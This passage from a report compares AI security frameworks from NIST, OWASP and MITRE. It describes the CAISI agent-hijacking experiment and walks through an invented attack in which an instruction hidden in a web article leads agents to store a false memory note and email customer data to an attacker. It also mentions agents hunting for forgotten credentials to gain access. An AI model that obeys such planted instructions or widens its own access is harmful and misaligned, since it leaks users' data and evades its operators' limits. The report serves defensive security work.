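| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Abusive sexual imagery, including of children |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models and software that nobody has properly traced or vetted |

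Information security, which includes prompt injection and data poisoning, is the main category for people who protect LLM applications. The data privacy and value chain categories also matter to them, since attackers may steal personal data or tamper with an outside component. Information security covers both models that write malware for criminals, which need limits on what they produce, and models that follow instructions in hostile emails, which need limits on the actions they can take. A company could make progress on one problem but not the other, so a single rating for the category would not be very informative.

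Each suggested action has a code that links it to the framework. For example, MS-2.7-007 falls under the Measure function, in a subcategory on evaluating security and resilience. The action is to have a red team test the system against prompt injection, attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction, and use of the system to attack others. The next action, MS-2.7-008, is to verify that fine-tuning has not weakened the safety and security controls. Both are sensible, but neither includes test cases, a minimum number of attempts or criteria for passing.

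### The draft Cyber AI Profile

Many security teams already organise their work around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which covers all kinds of computer systems. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; IR 8596), which NIST published as a draft in December 2025, applies the current version, CSF 2.0, to AI. Seven of its nine authors came from MITRE.

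NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas: protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI to protect other systems (Defend), and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the main part is a set of tables based on the CSF's six functions. For each CSF subcategory, the tables give AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. A company that already uses the CSF can therefore add AI to its existing plan and see what to do first.

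*AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) gives an example from the Govern function. To secure its AI, a company should make sure that the relevant teams know which business outcomes depend on AI and can assess the AI's decisions and respond to its errors. This would help a manager assign responsibilities, but an engineer would still have to work out what the teams need to see and which actions they must be able to stop.

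The draft deliberately uses "AI systems" broadly to cover agents, LLMs and older predictive tools, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. This should keep the profile from becoming obsolete when a new kind of product appears, but it also means that much of the advice has to suit both a spam filter and an agent that can spend money.

Mondaq's article predicts that regulators, auditors and plaintiffs will use the profile to judge whether a company has taken reasonable care. That may happen, but the profile is an early draft and could still change. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, and it held a workshop in January and three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, though, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

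The Cyber SI Profile on that page is the Cyber AI Profile under a new name, and it still covers ordinary AI products. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Which documents are current

NIST had not replaced the framework, the taxonomy or the Generative AI Profile when it last updated this table's source pages, between June and November 2026.

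| Document | Current version | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023 | Under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | In use, with no replacement |
| Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | Second edition, March 2025 | In use, with no successor |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST is reviewing comments |

The taxonomy is the only one of the four that NIST has replaced. The first edition came out in January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*, and the second followed less than 15 months later. By December 2026 the second was more than 20 months old. In June 2025 NIST added a note to its record of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues about an error on page x, where the index of attack identifiers begins, but left the correction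 for a future update.

The revision of the AI Risk Management Framework is partly political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Removing them should have little effect on the guidance about attackers. It could affect the Generative AI Profile more if NIST applies the same instruction there, because the profile's 12 risks include information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The profile lists confabulation, which is closer to what OWASP means by misinformation, as a separate risk.

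The new version's number will show roughly how much has changed, because NIST changes the first number only for major revisions and would call a minor one 1.1. NIST will not update the Playbook until it has revised the framework. It is also planning another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

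### What an engineer can do with them

The taxonomy can help an engineer securing the inbox agent turn a vague worry about prompt injection into a testable requirement: an outsider who can email the user, but knows nothing else about the system, must not be able to make the agent disclose private messages. This requirement specifies the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. It also rules out the weak test of typing a few hostile prompts into the agent as its user, because the outsider's text would arrive by email.

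The Generative AI Profile then tells the engineer to arrange a red-team exercise, and the taxonomy names open-source tools for it, such as Garak and PyRIT. The engineer still has to choose the attacks and decide how many to try. None of the four documents says whether an agent is safe enough to release if three out of 1,000 hostile emails succeed. The AI Risk Management Framework helps ensure that a named person makes that decision and has the test results to base it on.

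NIST has good reason not to set a universal limit, because a leak from a hospital's inbox may do far more harm than one from a sports club's. A failure rate would also be a poor standard for this attack. An outsider can keep sending emails until one works, and may then reuse the wording against every customer who has the agent.

A fixed restriction, such as code that blocks any message to a new address until the user confirms the address, would protect the user better. The taxonomy's advice to assume that injection will succeed supports this, but the taxonomy doesn't specify which permissions to remove or how to configure them. For those details, the engineer needs the email service's documentation and a catalogue of controls such as SP 800-53, which NIST is adapting to AI through control overlays.

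## NIST's work on securing AI agents

NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, has only two paragraphs on agent security, but by then NIST had already run its own attacks on an agent. It has since started work on which controls agents need and how other systems can identify them.

### The agent-hijacking test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests commercial AI systems. In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, its staff published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment on indirect prompt injection against agents, or "agent hijacking". The experiment used AgentDojo, an open-source test by researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank, each with simulated tools. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate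 task, and the data it reads along the way contains an attack directing it to a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more dangerous malicious tasks. These included downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user had a meeting with. The agent often carried out each of these.

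In the workspace setting, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks and measured them on held-back tasks, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to design it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks were designed for the workspace but also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

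The model is now old, so neither figure describes a current agent, but the reason for the difference still applies. Both tests used the same model, and only the attacks had improved. The 11% measured resistance to known attacks, so a buyer could infer little from it about how the model would do against someone who had studied it. A team that reruns the same public benchmark after every update may see steady progress while its agent remains open to new attacks, so it also needs people to look for them on each version. That costs more and makes results harder to compare over time, because a higher attack success rate may only mean that the testers were better.

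Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated, because a model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom scheme, and found that the average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. Repetition especially helps an attacker whose method rarely works. If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds on average once in 20 tries has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25. Since the average reached only 80%, the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time.

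An average can also hide the most important result. Attacks that ran a malicious script often succeeded and could give the attacker access to the rest of the user's computer. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, but a single success could do serious harm. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

### How a control overlay works

After a test shows that an agent is vulnerable, someone still has to choose safeguards. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, for this. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI in a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). A control overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. An overlay can change a control, add guidance on applying it and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often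 to scan for flaws. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

The concept paper, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, describes AI systems as mostly software but with different security challenges. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) argue that most of the necessary controls will still resemble those for any other software. Organisations that already apply the catalogue could then build on what they have, and auditors could use their existing procedures. Pillitteri and Vassilev propose four steps:

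1. Describe the use, such as employees asking an LLM questions about the company's own documents.
2. Assess the risks that AI brings to that use, such as someone corrupting the model.
3. Choose controls for each risk and tailor them. For a corrupted model, their example includes least privilege, integrity checks on software and controls on suppliers.
4. Compare the result with the controls the organisation already has, and find the gaps.

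NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. According to DHInsights, the concept paper's examples of single agents include coding assistants and the copilots that companies give their staff. The paper described the use of multi-agent systems as being at an early stage but likely to grow.

### Adapting least privilege to an agent

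Least privilege, control AC-06 in the catalogue, means giving people and programs only the access they need for their work. NIST (2026) outlines how it might tailor this control in the overlay for predictive AI. The outline extends least privilege to non-human identities, including AI agents. It suggests separate identities for the services that train, run and monitor a model, and accounts that can access only specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

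This control suits one of the outline's two examples, a system that screens job applicants' CVs, because the developers know in advance what data the system will need. The outline links the control to data poisoning but not to indirect prompt injection, which is the main reason to limit an agent's access.

An overlay for agents would have to deal with less predictable behaviour. The inbox agent needs only read access to summarise messages, but the user may then ask it to answer one. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. One solution is to grant permission for each task and withdraw it afterwards. The overlay would then have to specify who can grant permission and how long it lasts.

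The right permissions can also change during a task. Sending mail becomes riskier once a stranger's message is in the agent's context, even though the agent's account hasn't changed. Under the rule David C passes on, the agent should then lose permission to send mail. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorisation policies can change with an agent's context, for instance when the agent gets new tools.

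They also raise the problem of combined data. An agent with permission to read both a manager's calendar and the payroll could compare them, work out who is about to lose their job, and put this in a summary for someone who should not know. Checking access to each file separately would not prevent that.

In a multi-agent system, the overlay would also need a rule for delegation. A coordinating agent with access to a company's travel account should be able to give the booking agent permission for one purchase without giving it access to the whole account. An auditor could test whether the system enforces this form of least privilege by attempting a second purchase with the booking agent's credentials and confirming that the payment system refuses it.

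### Which overlays exist

None of the overlays had reached a public draft by early December 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's main page, offered only the concept paper and the outline for predictive AI. The page has a new title because NIST renamed the project COSIS in October, following the executive order on "super intelligence". NIST plans five reports, in this order:

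| Planned report | Subject | Text available in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Partial outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Description of the use only |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | Description of the use only |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Description of the uses only |

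The outline works through 11 controls as examples and names almost 50 more that NIST might include. All 11 examples add explanation, but none changes what the control requires, and only the one on vulnerability scanning fills in a value. It calls for a scan when the system goes live, after significant changes and at intervals the organisation chooses. NIST presents the examples as illustrations and invites suggestions for new controls, so the finished overlay could be more demanding. If it isn't, auditors will have little new to check.

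The outline also assumes that an organisation has implemented NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. A large federal agency may have done this, but a small company deploying its first agent probably hasn't and would need to implement those controls first.

NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it pushed back the target for the first two reports to between April and June 2026. It planned to finish all five in 2027, if it had the resources. Guidance on agents will come last even if NIST keeps to that plan.

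The overlays match controls to attack identifiers from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST published a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, so it may also have to revise some of those matches.

### The request for information

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's concern that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), CAISI wanted evidence for future guidelines and evaluation methods, and set a deadline of 9 March.

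Respondents wanted different things. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, said that users and agents expect detailed decisions about access, but much of the infrastructure for making them is still immature. For example, a company might want an agent to read only the invoices for one project, but its document store can only grant or deny access to a whole folder.

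The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted NIST to consider human control of agents and the resilience of society as well as ordinary security. It argued that people and companies would adopt agents more readily if NIST dealt with these problems. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition wrote from the perspective of companies that already use agents. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, both coalitions consider agents especially useful in cybersecurity because organisations face growing threats and agents can work at great speed and scale.

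Perplexity, an AI search company, based its answer to NIST on its experience running agents for millions of users and thousands of businesses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a version of it as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. An operator at this scale sees failures that a laboratory test may miss. But Perplexity would also be affected by any guidelines that follow, and may prefer ones that suit its own products. The same is true of companies that sell identity software. NIST can use such answers to learn which measures are practical, but it needs tests like its hijacking experiment to check whether they work.

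### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, while the request was still open. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation as partners. The initiative has three aims: to help industry develop standards for agents and strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity.

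The initiative is a programme of work, so it doesn't yet give developers safeguards to apply. Its effects may first appear in other organisations' protocols. For example, if MCP required every tool server to check who is calling it, developers would get that protection without reading NIST guidance. But NIST has less control over a protocol that industry writes, and companies that want rapid adoption may resist security checks that make it harder to connect an agent.

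The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions to take part early, before the standards affect what customers buy and what supervisors expect. This is sensible for a bank with enough lawyers to do so, but the standards may then reflect the needs of large organisations better than those of small ones.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

The easiest way to let an agent read someone's email is to give it that person's password. The agent can then do anything its user can, and the email service can't tell which of them sent a message. To cut off the agent, the user has to change the password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as a common pattern that repeats mistakes security teams have been trying to correct for decades.

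Another shortcut is an API key, a secret string that a program presents to use a service. Many keys stay valid for a long time and give access to everything the service offers. Developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds a key can use it. Agents make a leak more likely because they carry keys between many tools.

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates it. Many of the necessary standards already exist. One is OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app access to an account without revealing their password. For the inbox agent, it could work like this:

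1. The company registers the agent under an identifier of its own.
2. The user gives the agent permission to read mail for one hour.
3. A server issues a token, a temporary credential that records the agent, the user and the permission. It works only at the email service and expires after the hour.
4. The email service checks the token whenever the agent makes a request. If a stranger's email leads the agent to try to forward messages, the service refuses and records the attempt under the agent's identifier.
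5. The user or the company can revoke the token at any time, and the user's own access continues as before.

Someone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession often prevents this by requiring the sender to prove that it also has a secret key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, such as permission to send one message to one address.

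These measures can't ensure that an agent uses its access well, as one reader objected in a comment on the post. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent with strict permissions may search for forgotten credentials and use them to get more access. A company therefore has to remove old credentials throughout its systems as well as limit new ones.

Asking the user to approve each step is a weak substitute. In an attack called MFA bombing, a criminal who has someone's password sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Users of an agent that asks too often can similarly get into the habit of clicking "allow". SpruceID, an identity software company, suggested in its comments to NIST that each request for extra permission should make sense on its own, so that someone can review it later without having followed the agent's work. This would improve people's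 decisions, but there would still have to be few enough requests for people to read them.

### The agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026. The planned project covers identity, permissions and delegation, as well as logs of agents' actions and records of where their data came from. Those records could help a system block a payment when the request came from a stranger's web page.

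The project would begin with agents inside a company, such as office assistants, security tools and coding agents. This scope is more manageable because one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. The project would leave out agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. An online shop that receives an order from a customer's agent has a harder problem, since it doesn't control the agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

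Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in the listing for a talk called *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles that drew on them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. They also keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions, so that a model's output can't expand its access.

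NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples, but in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". By then, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was accepting new ones without a fixed deadline.

### From announcement to usable text

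The table shows how far each strand had got by early December 2026.

| Strand | Start | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking test | Published January 2025 | Results and code, with no separate consultation |
| Control overlays | August 2025 | Outline for predictive AI after five months, but no draft overlay after 15 |
| Request for information | January 2026 | Comment period ended in March |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme under way, with research and guidance promised |
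| Agent identity | February 2026 | Design principles after almost nine months, with the practice guide still to come |

Testers can download CAISI's additions to AgentDojo and run them on their own agents. Engineers got practical advice on credentials in the first identity post. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates that post to 27 August, less than seven months after the concept paper. Auditors who want a list of agent controls to check are still waiting for IR 8605D.

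In October, CAISI's successor helped write another document on agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). But it covers agents that exceed their instructions on their own, and its definition of an incident excludes those that an attacker has directed.

Organisations that deploy agents before NIST publishes the overlay can apply AC-06 from the existing catalogue and use short-lived tokens, which many identity products already support. They will have to decide for themselves which permissions each task needs, and may have to revise those decisions when the overlay is published.

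## One attack classified in each framework

A company that uses guidance from OWASP, MITRE and NIST has to describe the same incident in several vocabularies. This section compares those vocabularies using an invented attack on two agents.

A software company uses a research agent and an account agent to prepare contract renewals. The research agent searches the web for news about customers and saves notes in a memory that both agents read. The account agent looks up customer records and emails renewal offers. It can write to any address, because the people who handle contracts at its customers often change. The attack has five steps:

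1. An attacker publishes an article about the customers' industry and hides an instruction in it. The instruction states that an outside auditor must receive the list of customers due for renewal, and gives an email address.
2. The research agent reads the article while looking for news, and its model follows the instruction.
3. The research agent saves a note in the shared memory that renewal lists go to the auditor at this address.
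4. The research agent asks the account agent to send this month's list.
5. The account agent looks up the customers and emails their contact details and contract values to the attacker. Its own valid permissions cover both actions, so nothing blocks them.

The note stays in memory, so the account agent may send next month's list too, without any further effort by the attacker.

OWASP's 2026 LLM list cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a pre-deployment check, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Each of these agents would pass that check on its own. The research agent reads untrusted pages but has no private data, while the account agent has private data and can send email but never opens a web page. The shared memory and the delegated task connect them, so the company has to apply the check to both agents together.

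### Labels for each step

In the table, "Gap" means that a framework has no good entry for the step. It is followed by the nearest entry, if there is one. AI 100-2 is NIST's attack taxonomy, and the table uses the March 2025 edition. Another analyst could defend different labels for some steps.

| Step | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | ATLAS | AI 100-2 | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
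| 1. Attacker plants the instruction | Gap | Gap | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | A capability: control of a resource the model reads | Gap |
| 2. Research agent follows it | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection | SI-10 Information Input Validation, in part |
| 3. Research agent saves the note | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning (memory) | Gap; nearest is knowledge base poisoning | AC-06 Least Privilege; AC-16 Security and Privacy Attributes |
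| 4. Research agent delegates the task | Gap; nearest is LLM07 Misinformation | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, in part | Gap; nearest is a second indirect injection | Gap; nearest is a second indirect injection | Gap; nearest are IA-09 Service Identification and Authentication and SC-08 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity |
| 5. Account agent emails the data | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The goal: privacy compromise | AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement; AC-06 Least Privilege |

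The first step happens on a website that the company doesn't own. ATLAS covers this step because it is an attacker's action. OWASP's lists and SP 800-53 are about the company's own systems, so little in them applies until an agent opens the page.

SI-10 fits the second step more closely than its name suggests. NIST wrote it partly to stop programs from mistaking input for commands, which is also the problem in prompt injection. But the control relies on checking the format of inputs and screening them before they reach an interpreter, and a hostile instruction to an LLM can be valid English.

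The saved note fits two entries in the LLM list. Prompt Injection covers instructions that persist in memory, and Data and Model Poisoning, according to Respan, now applies wherever a system takes in, retrieves or reuses data. The control AC-16 covers labelling information. If the memory labelled the note as coming from a public web page, other code could refuse to act on it. An integrity check on the memory would be less useful, because it detects only unauthorised changes and the research agent has permission to write there.

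The delegated task is the hardest step to label. The research agent did send the message, and nobody altered it on the way, so authenticating both agents (IA-09) and protecting their messages in transit (SC-08) would not stop the attack. ASI07 fits only in part for the same reason. ASI03 describes the authority problem better, because the research agent has no access to customer records and gets them by directing an agent that does.

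All five frameworks can help with the last step. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises putting authorisation outside the model, so the company could have the email service decide whether a customer's data can go to the address, regardless of what the account agent had concluded about an auditor.

### What each framework counts

This attack involves nine risks from the two OWASP lists and five ATLAS techniques. It counts as one attack in AI 100-2, and four SP 800-53 controls would have helped at least a little against it. These counts are consistent because each framework classifies a different kind of thing.

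OWASP lists risks, which can exist before anyone attacks, so a reviewer could have recorded Excessive Agency on the day the company let the account agent email any address. ATLAS lists what attackers do, so it has no technique for an agent having too many permissions, only for an attacker's use of them. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) draws the same distinction between OWASP's categories of vulnerability and MITRE's record of adversary behaviour.

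AI 100-2 classifies the attack as a whole by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It treats everything after the injection as a consequence, so it offers little for the later steps. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards. A safeguard can work against many attacks, and the catalogue doesn't record which attack made it necessary.

Suppose the attacker changes the hidden instruction so that the account agent emails every customer false bank details for the next payment. In AI 100-2, the goal changes from privacy compromise to an integrity violation, but the identifier stays the same. In ATLAS, a technique from the Impact column replaces the exfiltration technique. In OWASP's list, Sensitive Information Disclosure no longer applies, but Excessive Agency still does. The choice of controls changes more than the OWASP labels suggest. A rule about where customer data can go wouldn't stop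 these emails, because they contain no confidential data and go to the right people. The company would instead need code that inserts the bank details from a record the agents can't edit.

A10 Networks, a networking and security company, says that one of OWASP's two lists covers how a system thinks and the other covers what it can do. This distinction is useful but approximate, because the LLM list includes Excessive Agency, which is about what a system can do. This attack falls on the line between the two lists. According to Respan, OWASP advises people to read both because many incidents fall there.

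### The same loss without an attacker

The company could lose the same kind of data by accident. Suppose the research agent reads a genuine article about a merger and confuses a customer with a firm that has a similar name. It saves a note that the firm's new owner now handles the customer's contract, and asks the account agent to send the terms to that owner. The account agent then emails them to a company that has no connection to the customer.

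Three entries in the LLM list apply, but Prompt Injection no longer does. The false note is Misinformation, the leak of the contract terms is Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the agent's ability to email anyone is still Excessive Agency. In the agentic list, the best match is Cascading Failures, since one agent's error spreads to another that acts on it. Agent Goal Hijack doesn't fit, because neither agent's goal has changed.

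ATLAS and AI 100-2 have no entry for an event without an attacker. NIST instead covers it under confabulation in the Generative AI Profile. SP 800-53 applies almost as before, because an email service that stops customer data going to unknown addresses would block this message too.

A company that files incidents only under ATLAS techniques would therefore record the theft but not the accident, even though both may harm the customer equally. The choice of framework also matters early in an investigation, when the company may know only that an agent emailed private data to a stranger. It can immediately record the incident under OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, and add an ATLAS technique if it later finds the hidden instruction.

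### Crosswalks between frameworks

Few companies want to build a table like the one above for every risk. A crosswalk saves some of that work by mapping the entries of one framework to those of another. For example, a supplier that organises its records by OWASP risk can use a crosswalk to answer a customer who asks about ATLAS techniques.

In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, OWASP put links to other frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to fixed versions of nine frameworks, which Invicti names:

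- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of common weaknesses in software and hardware
- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile
- from OWASP: the agentic Top 10, a list of data security risks and the AIVSS scoring system
- from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body: the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards

*OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, which SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP project, calls all nine frameworks external, but OWASP wrote three of them. Neither AI 100-2 nor SP 800-53 is among the nine. An engineer could use the appendix to get from an LLM risk to the agentic and ATLAS columns of the table above, but not to the two NIST columns.

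OWASP also has a larger crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links risks to safeguards and legal duties. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including standards from NIST and ISO and the EU's AI Act. It has grown quickly. In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an overview from April 2026, Guilherme Junior counted 41 vulnerabilities from three lists and 20 frameworks. Each file in the project shows which controls in a given framework address a given vulnerability.

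An engineer who has to act on the classification needs to know which individual controls apply. For FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, the April overview names whole families of SP 800-53 controls, such as AC for access control. That family includes least privilege, which could have limited the theft, but also rules for wireless networks, which are irrelevant to it.

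The project's web app lets a company select the frameworks it has implemented and see which OWASP risks remain uncovered. This is quick, but the result depends on what the company reports about itself. Guilherme Junior's project labels a score "Self-Assessed" if it is based only on ticked boxes, and gives its highest label only if test results or reports support at least 20 entries. This distinction is useful because a company can truthfully tick a framework without having configured any of its controls for an agent.

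### Why one entry has several matches

A crosswalk seldom pairs one entry with just one other. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a chapter of an online guide that maps 30 entries from three OWASP lists, matches Prompt Injection to two ATLAS techniques, LLM Prompt Injection and Craft Adversarial Data. The second match makes sense because an attacker may refine the wording of an injection until it gets past a model's defences.

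One ATLAS technique can also match several OWASP entries. In the invented attack, ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection corresponds to Prompt Injection in the LLM list and to Agent Goal Hijack in the agentic one. Craft Adversarial Data is broader still, and includes the altered inputs that Microsoft's red team used in 2020 to fool a model that allocated cloud resources. That attack involved no prompt. Although each link is reasonable by itself, someone who looked the attack up in ATLAS and followed the mapping back to OWASP would arrive at Prompt Injection, and might then recommend safeguards for an LLM that the system didn't have.

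A plain list of matches also doesn't show how well each one fits. Suppose a crosswalk matches Insecure Inter-Agent Communication to SC-08, the control that protects messages in transit. The match is sound, because encryption and integrity checks stop outsiders from reading or altering messages. But in a compliance report, it can make step 4 of the attack look covered even though SC-08 would not have stopped it. Crosswalks would be more useful if they recorded whether a control prevents a problem, limits the damage or only helps with some variants, and if they left a cell empty when nothing fits.

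CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* is more optimistic, stating that both lists "map cleanly" to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an ISO standard and the EU's AI Act. This claim is easiest to defend for the NIST framework, because its functions are so general that almost any risk belongs under all of them. A company should map, measure and manage prompt injection, misinformation and runaway costs alike. Such a mapping helps managers check that somebody is responsible for each risk, but gives engineers little help in choosing a safeguard.

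People also disagree about matches, and some now ask LLMs to produce them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends measuring how far an LLM and human reviewers agree, using a statistic called kappa that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 80% of the matches and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The Cloud Security Alliance considers a sample of 20 to 30 controls sufficient if it covers all the categories. That seems too few for a close comparison, because with 25 controls the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, which could mean poor or excellent agreement. Reviewers can also make the same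 mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove a match is correct.

Checking labels against the official list is easier to automate. LLMs sometimes invent a category or put a real subcategory under the wrong heading, and the result looks plausible to a human reader. Ordinary code can reject any label that doesn't match the list, as long as the version of the list is specified.

### What fixed versions prevent

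Suppose a company's compliance software maps LLM06 to AC-06 without giving a year. When someone entered the mapping, LLM06 was Excessive Agency, and AC-06, least privilege, was the right control. If the company now loads the 2026 names, LLM06 becomes Unbounded Consumption, and the software reports that least privilege protects the company from runaway model costs. Both codes are still valid, so an automatic check for invented labels would not find the error.

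Citing a specific version of each document prevents this. A mapping from LLM06:2025 to a stated edition of SP 800-53 keeps its meaning as long as both documents are available. An auditor who reads a 2025 finding can also look up what the tester meant, even if OWASP or MITRE has since renamed, split or moved the entry.

A fixed mapping can't include anything newer than the framework versions it uses. OWASP published its appendix in August 2026, and MITRE added Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection to ATT&CK in October. A company that relied on the appendix alone would miss the two ATT&CK entries closest to OWASP's top risk. Someone has to review the matches and issue a new edition. Guilherme Junior's project runs a weekly script that checks its sources for changes and opens a task for the maintainers, but they still have to judge whether the matches should change.

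### Which framework to use for which task

For a team building the two agents, the OWASP lists are the best place to start. Respan suggests naming, for each entry, the feature that makes the risk possible. Here the shared memory lets an injection persist, and the email tool lets it steal data. The team can then look for a safeguard in SP 800-53. Under AC-04, for example, the email service could send each customer's data only to addresses on that customer's record, and ask a person to confirm any new one. This would have stopped both the theft and the accident, though it would cause some delay when a customer's staff change.

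Testers need a precise description of the attacker, and AI 100-2 can help them write one. This attacker controls one public web page, knows little about the agents and wants customer data. ATLAS supplies actions to try. MITRE is also developing ready-made exercises. Its *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scenarios that include prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with scripts that let testers choose the model. It also describes plans to add such attacks to Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating attacks. A chatbot scenario covers only the start of the invented attack, so testers would have to write the steps for shared memory and delegation themselves.

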